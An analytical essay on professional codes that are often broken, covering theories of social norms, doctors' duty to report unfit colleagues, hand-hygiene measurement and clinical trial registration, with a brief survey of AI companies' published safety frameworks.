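# Professional codes of ethics that are widely broken, and what they show about AI companies' safety commitments

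## What it means for a code of conduct to exist when many people break it

A code of conduct is a published set of standards that a profession or company says its members or staff should meet. Medicine, law and engineering all have such codes, and students learn them before they qualify. Members often fall short of them. In one national survey of American physicians, nearly all agreed that a doctor should report a colleague who is unfit to practise, yet many of those who had known such a colleague had not reported them. The rule remains in the code, and a doctor who ignores it can still face discipline. In what sense is it still a rule of the profession? The same question now applies to AI companies, which have published their own safety standards since 2023.

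### Duties and goals

The answer depends partly on the kind of provision, because nobody expects to meet some parts of a code in full. In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964) distinguished a morality of duty from a morality of aspiration. Duties are the minimum that any shared undertaking needs to work at all, and a person who breaks one deserves blame. Aspiration concerns excellence, or what Fuller called "the fullest realization of human powers", and someone who falls short of it has missed a goal without breaking a rule.

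Fuller put duty and aspiration on a single scale, with a pointer marking where duty stops and aspiration begins. In *The Morality of Aspiration*, the legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg writes that reasons higher on the scale bind less strictly, are vaguer, and depend more on who interprets them. The ban on killing is near the bottom and the ideal of a just society is near the top. Giving money to the poor falls in a grey zone between them, because most people accept that they should give something but no rule sets how much.

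Doctors have both duties and ideals. They must get a patient's informed consent before treatment, but a good doctor also aims higher. Van der Burg points out that doctors do this in different ways. One puts most of her effort into better treatments for breast cancer, another into giving patients time and warmth. Every doctor falls short of such ideals somewhere, so these failures are ordinary and don't show that the profession has abandoned the ideals. Widespread treatment without consent, however, could show that it had abandoned a duty.

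One text can contain both strict obligations and aspirations. Van der Burg's example is the Dutch Medical Treatment Contracts Act, which combines strict rules with a general standard, "the care of a good caregiver". Late in the parliamentary debate, legislators added that doctors and courts should interpret this standard by reference to the professional standard. Van der Burg regrets the change because he thinks it reduced a goal to a duty. The opposite can also happen. He cites the trade lawyer John Jackson, who warned that when a treaty mixes the two, states may come to treat their strict obligations as mere aspirations.

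The rule about unfit colleagues is a duty in this sense, because it requires a specific act and a doctor who doesn't do it can be blamed. Fuller's distinction therefore only narrows the puzzle to duties that many people break.

### Three accounts of when a standard exists

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguishes rules from habits in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He compares a group's habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights with its rule that men bare their heads in church. People do both regularly, but nobody need criticise a person who skips the cinema. A man who keeps his hat on in church is criticised, and most of the group, often including the man himself, think the criticism is justified. Hart calls this the internal aspect of a rule, which requires at least some members to see the behaviour as a standard for everyone.

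Hart thinks a social rule requires general behaviour as well as this attitude, meaning that most of the group do what the rule requires when the occasion arises. He allows for a minority who break the rule and even refuse to accept it as a standard. He doesn't say how large that minority can be, and compares the question to how many hairs a man can have and still be bald. But a majority who break the rule is hard to fit into his account. If most doctors ignored an unwritten custom, Hart would have to say that it was no longer a social rule among doctors, even if they spoke warmly of it.

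Written codes are different because some body enacted them. In a later chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart describes legal systems in which officials share a "rule of recognition", a practice for identifying the system's rules (in Britain, roughly, that what Parliament enacts is law). A rule in such a system can be valid, and in that sense exist, even if people generally disregard it, unless the system provides that long-ignored rules lapse. Hart was writing about law, but a profession in which one body adopts the code and another hears complaints seems similar enough for the point to carry over. The reporting rule exists as long as those bodies keep treating the code as authoritative. That means only that a complaint could succeed, not that doctors usually follow the rule.

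A duty still holds when enforcement is weak. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart points out that a man can have an obligation to report for military service even if he has bribed the police and has no chance of being caught. But he concedes that there would be little point in talking about anyone's obligations if sanctions were generally unlikely.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), starts instead from what individuals prefer and expect. She imagines a country where many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is common and tolerated. Knowing that a person condemns bribery is a poor guide to whether that person will pay a bribe. Her definition of a social norm, in the book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, is meant to do better. Take a population P and a rule R for some type of situation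 in which people's interests partly conflict. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P, the "conditional followers", satisfy two conditions:

- They know that R exists and applies to situations of this type.
- They prefer to follow R, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it (for some people, the others must also be ready to punish).

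The population follows the norm only if enough of these conditional followers believe that most others follow it and expect them to do the same. So a norm can exist while few people act on it. Suppose 90 out of 100 doctors would report an unfit colleague if they thought that most doctors did so and expected the same of them, but only 20 of those 90 think this. The norm exists, and about 20 doctors are disposed to act on it.

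A rule that most people break can be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense only if they would follow it once they believed that others did. But she reserves the term for informal norms and excludes codified rules. Her definition therefore applies to the unwritten expectations among doctors, which may or may not match the clause in the code.

People can also dodge a norm without breaking it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of how the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. A doctor who deliberately avoids finding out why a colleague's hands shake does something similar.

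Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood set weaker conditions for a norm than Hart or Bicchieri. In their book *Explaining Norms* (2013), a principle is a norm in a group if and only if a significant proportion of members hold the matching normative attitudes (such as judging that one ought to comply or disapproving of those who don't) and a significant proportion know this. A norm can therefore exist even if nobody complies. The philosopher Gerald Gaus (2014), in a review also titled *Explaining Norms*, retells the thought experiment behind this account. The imaginary "Moldovans" all judge that one should not urinate in public swimming pools, and they disapprove of it and feel guilty about it. Yet they all do it, each wrongly believing that the others don't. Brennan and his co-authors think it obvious that the Moldovans have a norm against it. If that is right,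 Hart's requirement of general practice is too strong.

A second thought experiment is aimed at Bicchieri's account of norms. Henderson (2014), in a *Book Review* for the journal *Ethics*, describes the "Philanthropians", who judge that everyone must give half their income to feed the poor and disapprove of anyone who gives less. But they don't want to give, even if others do, and they spend the money on luxuries. Bicchieri would say that the Philanthropians have no norm of giving, while Brennan and his co-authors say that they do. Henderson doubts that the case is coherent, since people who disapprove of stingy donors presumably care at least a little about what others do with their money.

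Gaus objects to the method. Whether English speakers would call something a "norm" matters little, he argues, if the aim is to explain behaviour, and Bicchieri's model has produced surprising predictions that experiments support. This seems right where the question is what people will do. It has less force where the question is whether a profession can fairly blame a member who breaks its code. There shared attitudes look like the relevant fact, and Brennan and his co-authors do say that the core function of norms is to make people accountable to one another. (Both reviewers doubt that this follows from the definition. Gaus disapproves of eating sushi, he says, but doesn't hold sushi eaters to account.)

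The three accounts need different evidence about the doctors. Evidence that disciplinary bodies still apply the rule would help show that it is valid in Hart's sense. Bicchieri's test requires knowing what doctors would do if they expected their colleagues to report. The survey mostly bears on the third account, which has two conditions. It shows that doctors endorse the duty, which is the first condition, but it doesn't show whether they know that other doctors endorse it too.

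### Beliefs, policies and the count of occasions

Social psychologists use "injunctive norm" for what people in a group believe they ought to do, and "descriptive norm" for what they believe members of the group usually do. Both are beliefs, so a descriptive norm can be false, as it is among the Moldovans. The terms correspond roughly to Bicchieri's "normative" and "empirical" expectations, although she uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly, for things like fashions and fads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes her view that people's conduct matches their normative beliefs only when they prefer to conform if others do and believe that others will. When a profession has a strong injunctive norm and a weak descriptive one, we should therefore expect a good deal of rule-breaking from people who sincerely endorse the rule.

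An organisation can also keep a formal policy for outsiders to see while its daily work runs on other rules. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed this idea, called decoupling, in 1977. Frequent breaches alone don't establish decoupling, because staff who try to follow a policy and fail can break it just as often. One also needs to know which rules managers follow when they train, fund and promote people.

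The figure that most people want is the compliance rate: of all the occasions on which a rule applied, the share on which people followed it. It needs a count of every such occasion, and for many rules nobody has one. Take the duty to report an unfit colleague, with invented numbers. A hospital's files for one year show 40 occasions on which a doctor knew of an unfit colleague. On 30 of them the doctor made a report; the other 10 came to light later, through lawsuits. The compliance rate appears to be

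30 / 40 = 75%.

Now a confidential survey turns up 60 more occasions on which a doctor knew and told nobody. The number of reports is still 30, but the rule applied 100 times, so the rate is

30 / (40 + 60) = 30%.

The doctors' behavior was the same in both calculations. Under a duty to report, every occasion missing from the files is a breach, so the official compliance rate can only be too high. The measured rate tends to be too low for a rule whose breaches make news while compliance goes unnoticed.

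Surveys often count people instead of occasions. A doctor who has known four unfit colleagues and reported three of them counts as having broken the rule, though she followed it 75% of the time. Such a survey can show that many doctors have broken the rule, but it can't show whether doctors usually break it, because it doesn't measure the compliance rate.

### What AI developers have published

AI developers have made pledges to governments and written their own policies. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies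 on how a company tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does about those risks.

Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a named capability, a named safeguard must be in place first. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) presents them as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily, and includes a promise to delay deployment if needed. For example, Anthropic's policy of May 2025 requires stronger security and stronger limits on use for a model that can give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

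By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR counts nine that set capability thresholds, nine that give conditions for halting deployment and eight that give conditions for halting development. Around the same time, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six Seoul signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

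The companies' wording ranges from a duty to something the company might do, which is weaker than a goal. Meta wrote that if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". All twelve companies set out how they will update their frameworks. Anthropic has updated its policy often, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026.

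## Doctors' duty to report unfit colleagues

The American Medical Association (AMA) sets out this duty in Opinion 9.4.2 of its code of ethics, *Reporting Incompetent or Unethical Behaviors by Colleagues*. A doctor who knows or strongly suspects that a colleague's conduct threatens patients should tell the clinical authorities, such as the hospital's peer review body. If the threat is immediate, the doctor should go directly to the state licensing board. Doctors who receive such reports should evaluate them objectively and tell the reporting doctor when someone has taken appropriate action.

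A 1991 report by the AMA's ethics council traces the duty to report unfit colleagues to Thomas Percival, an English physician whose 1803 treatise became the basis of the AMA's first code. Percival also told doctors not to tell patients anything that might damage a colleague's reputation, so the duty was in tension with loyalty to colleagues from the start. In 1912 the AMA strengthened the duty, telling doctors to expose corrupt or dishonest colleagues "without fear or favor".

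Many states also make reporting a legal duty. Since 2019, for example, North Carolina has required doctors to report colleagues who they believe have had sexual contact with patients, as the North Carolina Medical Board explains in a podcast. MDLinx's *4 common reasons doctors get disciplined by state medical boards* quotes the national federation of state medical boards as saying that fines for failing to report reach $100,000 in some states.

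### Two surveys of American doctors

The best evidence on whether doctors follow the rule comes from *Professionalism in Medicine* (Campbell, Regan and colleagues, 2007), which sampled 3,504 practising doctors in six specialties and got 1,662 responses, a weighted response rate of 58%. Of these doctors, 96% agreed that doctors should report colleagues who are impaired (unable to practise safely because of illness, drink or drugs) or incompetent. But 45% of those who had known of such a colleague in their own hospital or practice in the previous three years had failed to report one at least once.

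The study asked doctors whether they had reported such colleagues always, usually, sometimes or never, according to a summary by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation. The 45% are all those who didn't choose "always", including those who usually reported. The figure is easy to misread, and a table in O'Reilly (2007), *Survey: Physicians falling short on professionalism*, published in the AMA's own newspaper, wrongly gives 45% as the share who always reported.

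By their own account, the same doctors kept some other rules much better. Fewer than 1% said they had told a patient or family something untrue, and 11% said they had breached confidentiality. The gaps were widest where doctors had to police one another. The bioethicist Robert Baker told O'Reilly that this was unsurprising, because doctors also have a deep "ethics of loyalty" to their peers that conflicts with the formal code. If Baker is right, many of the doctors who stayed silent were following that ethic of loyalty instead of the code.

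The Boston group repeated the survey in 2009 with changed questions, this time in seven specialties. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) reports responses from 1,891 of 2,938 eligible doctors (64%). Only 64% of respondents completely agreed that physicians should report all significantly impaired or incompetent colleagues. Seventeen percent (309 doctors) had direct personal knowledge of such a colleague in the previous three years, and 67% of them had reported the most recent one.

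| | 2003–04 survey | 2009 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Answers counted as agreement | "Agree completely" or "agree somewhat" | "Completely agree" only |
| Share agreeing with the duty | 96% | 64% |
| Question about conduct | How often did you report? | Did you report in the most recent case? |
| Share who fell short | 45%, at least once in three years | 33%, in the most recent case |

Support for the duty was about the same in both surveys. The 96% combines two levels of agreement, as PsychiatryOnline noted at the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Small-practice physicians among most reluctant to report impaired, incompetent colleagues* reports that another 31% of doctors "somewhat" agreed in 2009, which brings that year's total to 95%. DesRoches and her co-authors had revised questions on which nearly everyone agreed, because these could not distinguish one doctor from another. They counted only complete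 agreement because the AMA's code and many state laws require doctors to report every case.

The drop from 45% to 33% also doesn't necessarily mean that conduct improved. A doctor who knew of three unfit colleagues, kept quiet about the first two and reported the third would count as falling short in the earlier survey but not in the later one. DesRoches herself said that the results were not comparable, in an interview for O'Reilly (2010), *Physicians reluctant to report impaired colleagues, study says*.

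The 2009 figures are more useful because they separate doctors who accept the whole duty from those who accept it with reservations. A doctor who "somewhat" agrees with reporting all unfit colleagues may think that doctors should report the dangerous ones and speak privately to the rest, and can stay silent without hypocrisy. The question about conduct is also better because it covers one occasion per doctor, so 67% is a rough estimate of the compliance rate, which the 45% was not.

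The estimated reporting rate is probably too high. Doctors may not want to admit that they stayed silent, and DesRoches and colleagues call their figure for non-reporting a likely lower bound. On the other hand, they could not check whether the unreported doctors were unfit. Some respondents may have judged a colleague incompetent because they disagreed about a diagnosis, in which case staying silent broke no rule.

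The survey also asked the 309 doctors whether they had ever failed to report during those three years for any of several reasons:

- 19% thought that someone else was taking care of the problem.
- 15% believed that nothing would happen as a result.
- 12% feared retribution.
- 10% thought that it was not their responsibility.
- 9% believed that the colleague would face excessive punishment.

These percentages are shares of all 309 doctors, of whom only about 105 had failed to report their most recent case. The 58 who thought someone else was dealing with the problem could therefore be as many as 55% of those who didn't report. News coverage often presents the percentages as shares of the doctors who kept silent, which makes every reason look rarer than it was.

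### Britain, and the argument about self-regulation

The researchers also surveyed British doctors in 2009, and *Professional values and reported behaviours of doctors in the USA and UK* (Roland, Rao and colleagues, 2011) compared the two countries and found similar results. In the UK, 59.3% of doctors completely agreed with the duty to report, as did 63.1% in the US. Of those who knew of an unfit colleague, 72.7% of British and 65.3% of American doctors had reported the case, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Only 40% of the British sample responded.

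The two countries differed more in whether doctors stopped referring patients to an unfit colleague. Of the doctors who knew of one, 72.4% of the Americans had stopped, against 17.2% of the British, who often have less choice about where to refer. Most of the Americans therefore took the danger seriously enough to steer their own patients away, but this did nothing to protect other doctors' patients. Among doctors who hadn't reported, fear of retribution also looked more common in Britain (34.2% against 12.4%), although the numbers were too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

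Matthew Wynia, who directed the AMA's Institute for Ethics, argued in an editorial published alongside the 2009 results that they were "a frontal assault on a basic premise of medical professionalism", namely that doctors can police themselves. The AMA's 1991 report had said that society lets doctors do so as long as this protects the public, and tends to impose outside control when it doesn't. Colleagues are supposed to be the first line of defence, but Wynia concluded that individual doctors "cannot always be relied on" to report (quoted in Scientific American's *Many physicians fail to report incompetent or incapacitated colleagues*).

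Edward Langston, an AMA trustee, replied that only 5% of the surveyed doctors had failed to report a colleague when they should have. That is about right, since 105 out of 1,891 is 5.6%. But most of those 1,891 doctors had no unfit colleague to report, so they can't be counted as following the rule. Wynia's claim should instead be compared with the 67% reporting rate among doctors who did have one.

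A better reply is that several doctors often know about the same colleague. If three of them know, and each independently has a two-thirds chance of reporting, the chance that nobody reports is (1/3)³, or about 4%. But their choices are unlikely to be independent. The most common reason for silence was the belief that someone else was handling the problem, and if all three believe this, nobody reports.

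Wynia's conclusion seems right if it means that peer reporting can't be the only safeguard. Wynia wanted to keep the duty, and told O'Reilly that "we should absolutely enforce that" alongside other checks, such as recertification. According to I.M. Matters (2010), the editorial also allowed a more hopeful reading, because most doctors at least accepted the obligation.

### Where matters stand in the 2020s

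No national survey since 2009 seems to have asked American doctors what they actually did about an unfit colleague. More recent surveys ask what they would do. *Would You Report an Impaired Physician?* (Reese, 2018) reports that 78% of 7,500 doctors surveyed by Medscape, a medical news site, said they would report an impaired colleague. DesRoches told Reese that hypothetical questions often get "an idealized answer". In 2024 Medscape asked 1,017 doctors why they might not report incompetence or unethical behaviour. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Professional dilemmas physicians face*, 53% mentioned uncertainty about what they had seen or heard and 35% mentioned retaliation. The 35% can't be compared with the 12% who said in 2009 that fear of retaliation had actually kept them silent, because the 2024 question was about what might stop doctors from reporting.

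British doctors appear to have become less confident about speaking up. The British Medical Association found that 26% of 1,578 doctors in 2024 would not feel confident raising concerns about patient care, compared with 10% of about 7,900 in 2018, according to The Independent. These concerns include understaffing and many other problems as well as unfit colleagues. In a 2025 survey by the General Medical Council, the UK regulator, 21% of British doctors in training did not feel confident approaching a senior doctor with concerns about a patient's treatment, LBC reported. The council opened a consultation on its guidance about raising concerns that October, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Patient safety concerns must be raised and acted on, GMC warns* (2025).

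Australia has a national legal duty to report. *Notifications* (2025), from Ahpra, the country's health practitioner regulator, records 1,542 mandatory reports in the year to June 2025, 503 of them about doctors. The total was 32% higher than the year before. Practitioners may have become more willing to report, or there may have been more misconduct to report. Ahpra can't tell which from its files, because they don't include cases that practitioners didn't report.

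### What hand washing shows about measurement

Nobody can count how often a doctor privately realises that a colleague is unfit. Researchers can, however, measure how often staff follow another medical rule, which is to clean their hands before and after touching a patient. Usually a trained observer watches staff on the ward, but electronic systems can record the same behaviour when nobody is watching.

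*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) used a hospital's electronic location system to measure the Hawthorne effect, the change in people's behaviour when they know that someone is observing them. For eight months, the system recorded every use of soap and hand rub in two units and tracked the hospital's hand hygiene auditors. Staff used each dispenser within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight at the same moments. The week before, staff had used the dispensers in view 1.07 times an hour.

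The rate was only 1.50 in the few minutes before the auditors appeared, so it seems that their arrival raised it, not that they happened to come when the wards were busy. The rate did not change significantly inside patients' rooms, which suggests that the effect was confined to places where staff could see the auditor.

These figures are rates of use, not compliance rates. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a Brazilian study of two rooms in an intensive care unit, human observers recorded 64.7% compliance while an electronic system running at the same time recorded 70.6%. With no observer present, the system recorded 40.3% (10,642 of 26,421 occasions). The two methods roughly agreed when used together, so most of the drop probably reflects what staff did. However, the unobserved hours included nights, when work is different.

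Measured compliance with hand hygiene also depends on who is watching. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) reports 70% compliance in a German intensive care unit when a trained student observed the staff. A well-known hygiene specialist had for years recorded 80% to 85% in the same unit. The paper's estimate for compliance without an observer is about 53%, but the true rate may be lower. Hand cleaning fell by a third as soon as the student left, from 3.9 times per patient per hour to 2.6, which would put compliance nearer 47%.

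So the same hospital unit can have a compliance rate of 85%, 70% or around 50%, depending on how it is measured. The staff knew the rule and were able to follow it, so more training would probably not have helped much. The 67% figure for the reporting duty comes from a method that tends to give high rates, because doctors were describing their own conduct to researchers they knew were studying professionalism. We don't know how far below 67% the true rate is. The hand-washing figures can't be used to correct it, because a doctor risks much more by reporting a friend than by taking a few seconds to clean their hands.

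### What the duty still does

All American doctors are subject to the same code, but how often they follow it varies widely by workplace. In the 2009 survey, 76% of doctors in hospitals and clinics who knew of an unfit colleague had reported the latest case, as had 77% of those in universities and medical schools. In practices with one or two doctors, the figure was 44%. Only 63 doctors in those small practices knew of a case, so the true figure could be from 30% to 57%, but even 57% is well below the hospital rate.

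Belief explains only part of this difference. Doctors in small practices were less likely than hospital doctors to endorse the duty completely (58% against 70%), but the gap in reporting was much larger. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that isolated doctors may not know how to report, or may depend on referrals from the people they would be reporting. Hospital doctors can usually go to a department head or a peer review committee. Graduates of foreign medical schools also reported less often than American graduates (45% against 73%), perhaps because they felt more exposed to retaliation.

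Laws can give some protection to doctors who fear retaliation for reporting a colleague. Most US states give them immunity from lawsuits, according to Mansky (2010), who ran Nevada's assistance programme for impaired professionals, but immunity doesn't bring back lost referrals. Australia has gone further. Since December 2025, it has been an offence there to threaten, dismiss or refuse to employ a person for involvement in a complaint, with a maximum fine of 60,000 Australian dollars for an individual and twice that for an organisation (Ahpra, 2026). It is too early to know whether more doctors will report as a result. In the 2009 American survey, 36 doctors said that fear had kept them silent, compared with about 105 who had not reported their latest case. Removing fear entirely might therefore have changed the minds of at most about a third of the silent doctors.

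Giving feedback to doctors who report a colleague might do as much, and it costs less. Forty-six doctors had stayed silent because they thought nothing would happen, and DesRoches and her co-authors recommend telling doctors confidentially what came of their reports. The AMA's ethics council asked for the same thing in 1991. The request apparently did little to persuade doctors that reports lead to action, but no study here tests what happens when hospitals give this feedback.

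The legal duty may have some effect of its own. In Texas, where the law required individual doctors to report, doctors made 12% of the complaints to the licensing board in 1985 and 1986. In New York, their share between 1975 and 1978 was just over 3%. Both figures come from the AMA's 1991 report, but the comparison is weak because they cover different decades and the states differ in many other ways. The report adds that complaints from doctors and hospitals lead to discipline more often than complaints from patients do. So even a duty that many doctors ignore can bring a board some of its most useful information.

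A medical board can also punish doctors for not reporting a colleague. In 1987 Minnesota's board reprimanded and fined three doctors who had not reported a partner's drug or alcohol dependence. They had enrolled the partner in a treatment programme and taken steps to stop him from practising while intoxicated. The law still required them to tell the board, though many doctors would probably say that these three had taken care of the problem.

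## Medical researchers' duty to register trials and publish the results

Researchers who test treatments on patients should register each trial before it starts by posting on a public website what they will test and how they will judge success. When the trial ends, they should publish the results, whatever they are. Many researchers fail to do one or both. Outsiders can measure how often researchers comply because overdue trials appear on a public list, whereas a doctor's silence about a colleague usually leaves no trace.

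### How missing and altered results mislead doctors

Even a useless drug will sometimes look effective by chance. Suppose 20 teams test the same useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of finding an apparent benefit. On average, one team will find one. If only that team publishes, doctors will read about the one successful trial and not the 19 failures.

Missing results can also hide harm. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 over the suppression of trial results. The results showed that the antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

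A published trial can mislead too. Most trials measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. Researchers should choose one or a few of these in advance as primary outcomes, on which they will judge the treatment, and the rest are secondary. If a trial of a useless drug measures 12 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit, the chance that at least one does is

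1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

Researchers who choose the primary outcome after seeing the data could report a success almost half the time. Readers can detect this only by comparing the paper with a plan the researchers filed beforehand.

### From a declaration to a law

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. It is the best-known code of ethics for research on people. A revision in 2000 added a duty to publish negative as well as positive results, and one in 2008 added a duty to register every trial in a public database before recruiting the first participant. The association can't punish anyone, but under the Declaration, journals should reject research that breaks its principles.

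The World Health Organization (WHO) issued its own statement in 2015, calling for the methods and results of all trials to be public. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, welcomed it because doctors, patients and campaigners could now "point at an unambiguous statement" whenever someone withheld results. (Ben Goldacre is an Oxford doctor who has worked on most of the audits described below.)

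*Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* (Kirillova 2012) notes that the main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004 a committee of editors from leading medical journals announced that their journals would consider trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had registered them before enrolment. This rule is easy for editors to apply, but it gives them no power over researchers who publish elsewhere or don't publish at all.

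Ten years later, many researchers still registered their trials late. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* looked at 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered only 698 of them (64%) in advance, but 750 had led to journal articles. The results of at least 52 trials were therefore published without advance registration, though not necessarily in the journals that required it.

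The US Congress made part of this duty a legal requirement in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). The act requires the sponsor of certain trials (the company, institution or person in charge) to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome from the last patient. People disagreed about which trials the act covered until a rule that took effect in 2017 settled most of the question. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

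The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, enforces the law in stages. It first sends the sponsor a preliminary notice. If the sponsor does nothing, the FDA sends a formal notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that still hasn't corrected the breach after 30 days may be fined more than $10,000 a day. The government can also withhold federal grants, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*.

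The law is much narrower than the ethical duty. In October 2020, thirty British universities had 1,468 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov that had been completed more than 13 months earlier but had no results posted there. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, only four of these trials fell under the US law. For the others, neither British nor European law required results on a register in this form, although WHO's standard did.

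### How many trials meet the deadline

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) was the first full audit of compliance with the 2017 rule. The researchers downloaded all 316,342 trials on the register on 16 September 2019 and used the rule's criteria to identify those whose results were due. They excluded doubtful cases and trials with official permission to delay, which left 4,209 trials.

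| Results on the register by September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Late | 964 | 22.9% |
| None | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The compliance rate was thus about 41%, but the deadline still had an effect. Sponsors posted results much more often as it approached, and the median trial missed it by only 59 days. Many sponsors seem to have aimed to meet it.

After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that drug and device companies had about three times universities' odds of reporting on time. Experience mattered even more. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. The US government's trials had the lowest compliance rate of any group, at 31.4%.

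These differences bear on a dispute about why sponsors don't report. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in April 2026 that companies were "far too often" suppressing unfavourable results. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), by two lawyers who advise sponsors, instead blames most failures on missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. The audit mostly supports the lawyers. If concealment were the main cause, we would expect companies with a product to sell to report less often than universities, and a sponsor's experience to matter less. But overdue company trials were more likely than overdue university trials to stay unreported, as we would expect if some companies were hiding bad results.

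### Outcomes that change between the plan and the paper

DeVito and his co-authors checked whether results appeared, but not whether they matched the original plan. An earlier project had done this for 67 trials. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, took every trial that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each paper with the plan that its researchers had filed before starting. All five journals were on the public list of those endorsing CONSORT, a guideline on how to report trials. CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes as long as the paper declares the changes and explains them. (The COMPare team did so in its own paper, which discloses two outcomes that weren't in the original protocol.)

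The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes, or 5.4 per trial, without declaring them as new. In all, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) broke the guideline in some way, though the standard is strict and one missing minor outcome is enough to fail. More worryingly, 13 trials (19%) left out at least one planned primary outcome altogether.

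The team then sent the journals a short letter about each of the 58 trials, listing the discrepancies without commenting on anyone's motives. The journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
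| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |

The two journals that rejected every letter had the best records on primary outcomes, so a journal's willingness to print corrections is not a reliable sign of the quality of its papers. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters it received, but after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* published its letters only as online comments, though it formally corrected one trial report.

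The editors disagreed. Those at *Annals* wrote that plans can be flawed, and that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". This doesn't answer the criticism, because CONSORT allows changes as long as authors declare them. Editors at *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said that they lacked the space to report every planned outcome. That has some merit for a trial with dozens of secondary outcomes, which researchers may spread over several papers. But the same papers included new outcomes, and a sentence saying that other results would follow takes little space.

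The *New England Journal* also said that any interested reader could compare a paper with its plan. The COMPare team took one to seven hours per trial to do this, and few doctors have the time. When the team cited CONSORT, the journal replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply" with it.

That reply is better evidence of decoupling than the discrepancies are, because a journal on the public list of endorsers told critics that its editors relied on their own judgement. The other journals are harder to classify. Editors at *JAMA* and *Annals* said they checked outcomes carefully, so they may have believed they were following the guideline.

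### Whether registration changed what trials found

If registration makes it harder for researchers to choose a flattering outcome after a trial, positive results should become rarer. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

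Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health, which supports the idea that registration was responsible. If the researchers had been free to pick their primary outcome at the end, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

But other things changed over the same period. Routine heart care may have improved, making it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit, and Kaplan and Irvin could not rule this out. The institute also became directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, and its staff may have held researchers to their plans. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out a shift towards tougher comparisons, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, but they say their data can't show that registration caused the fall.

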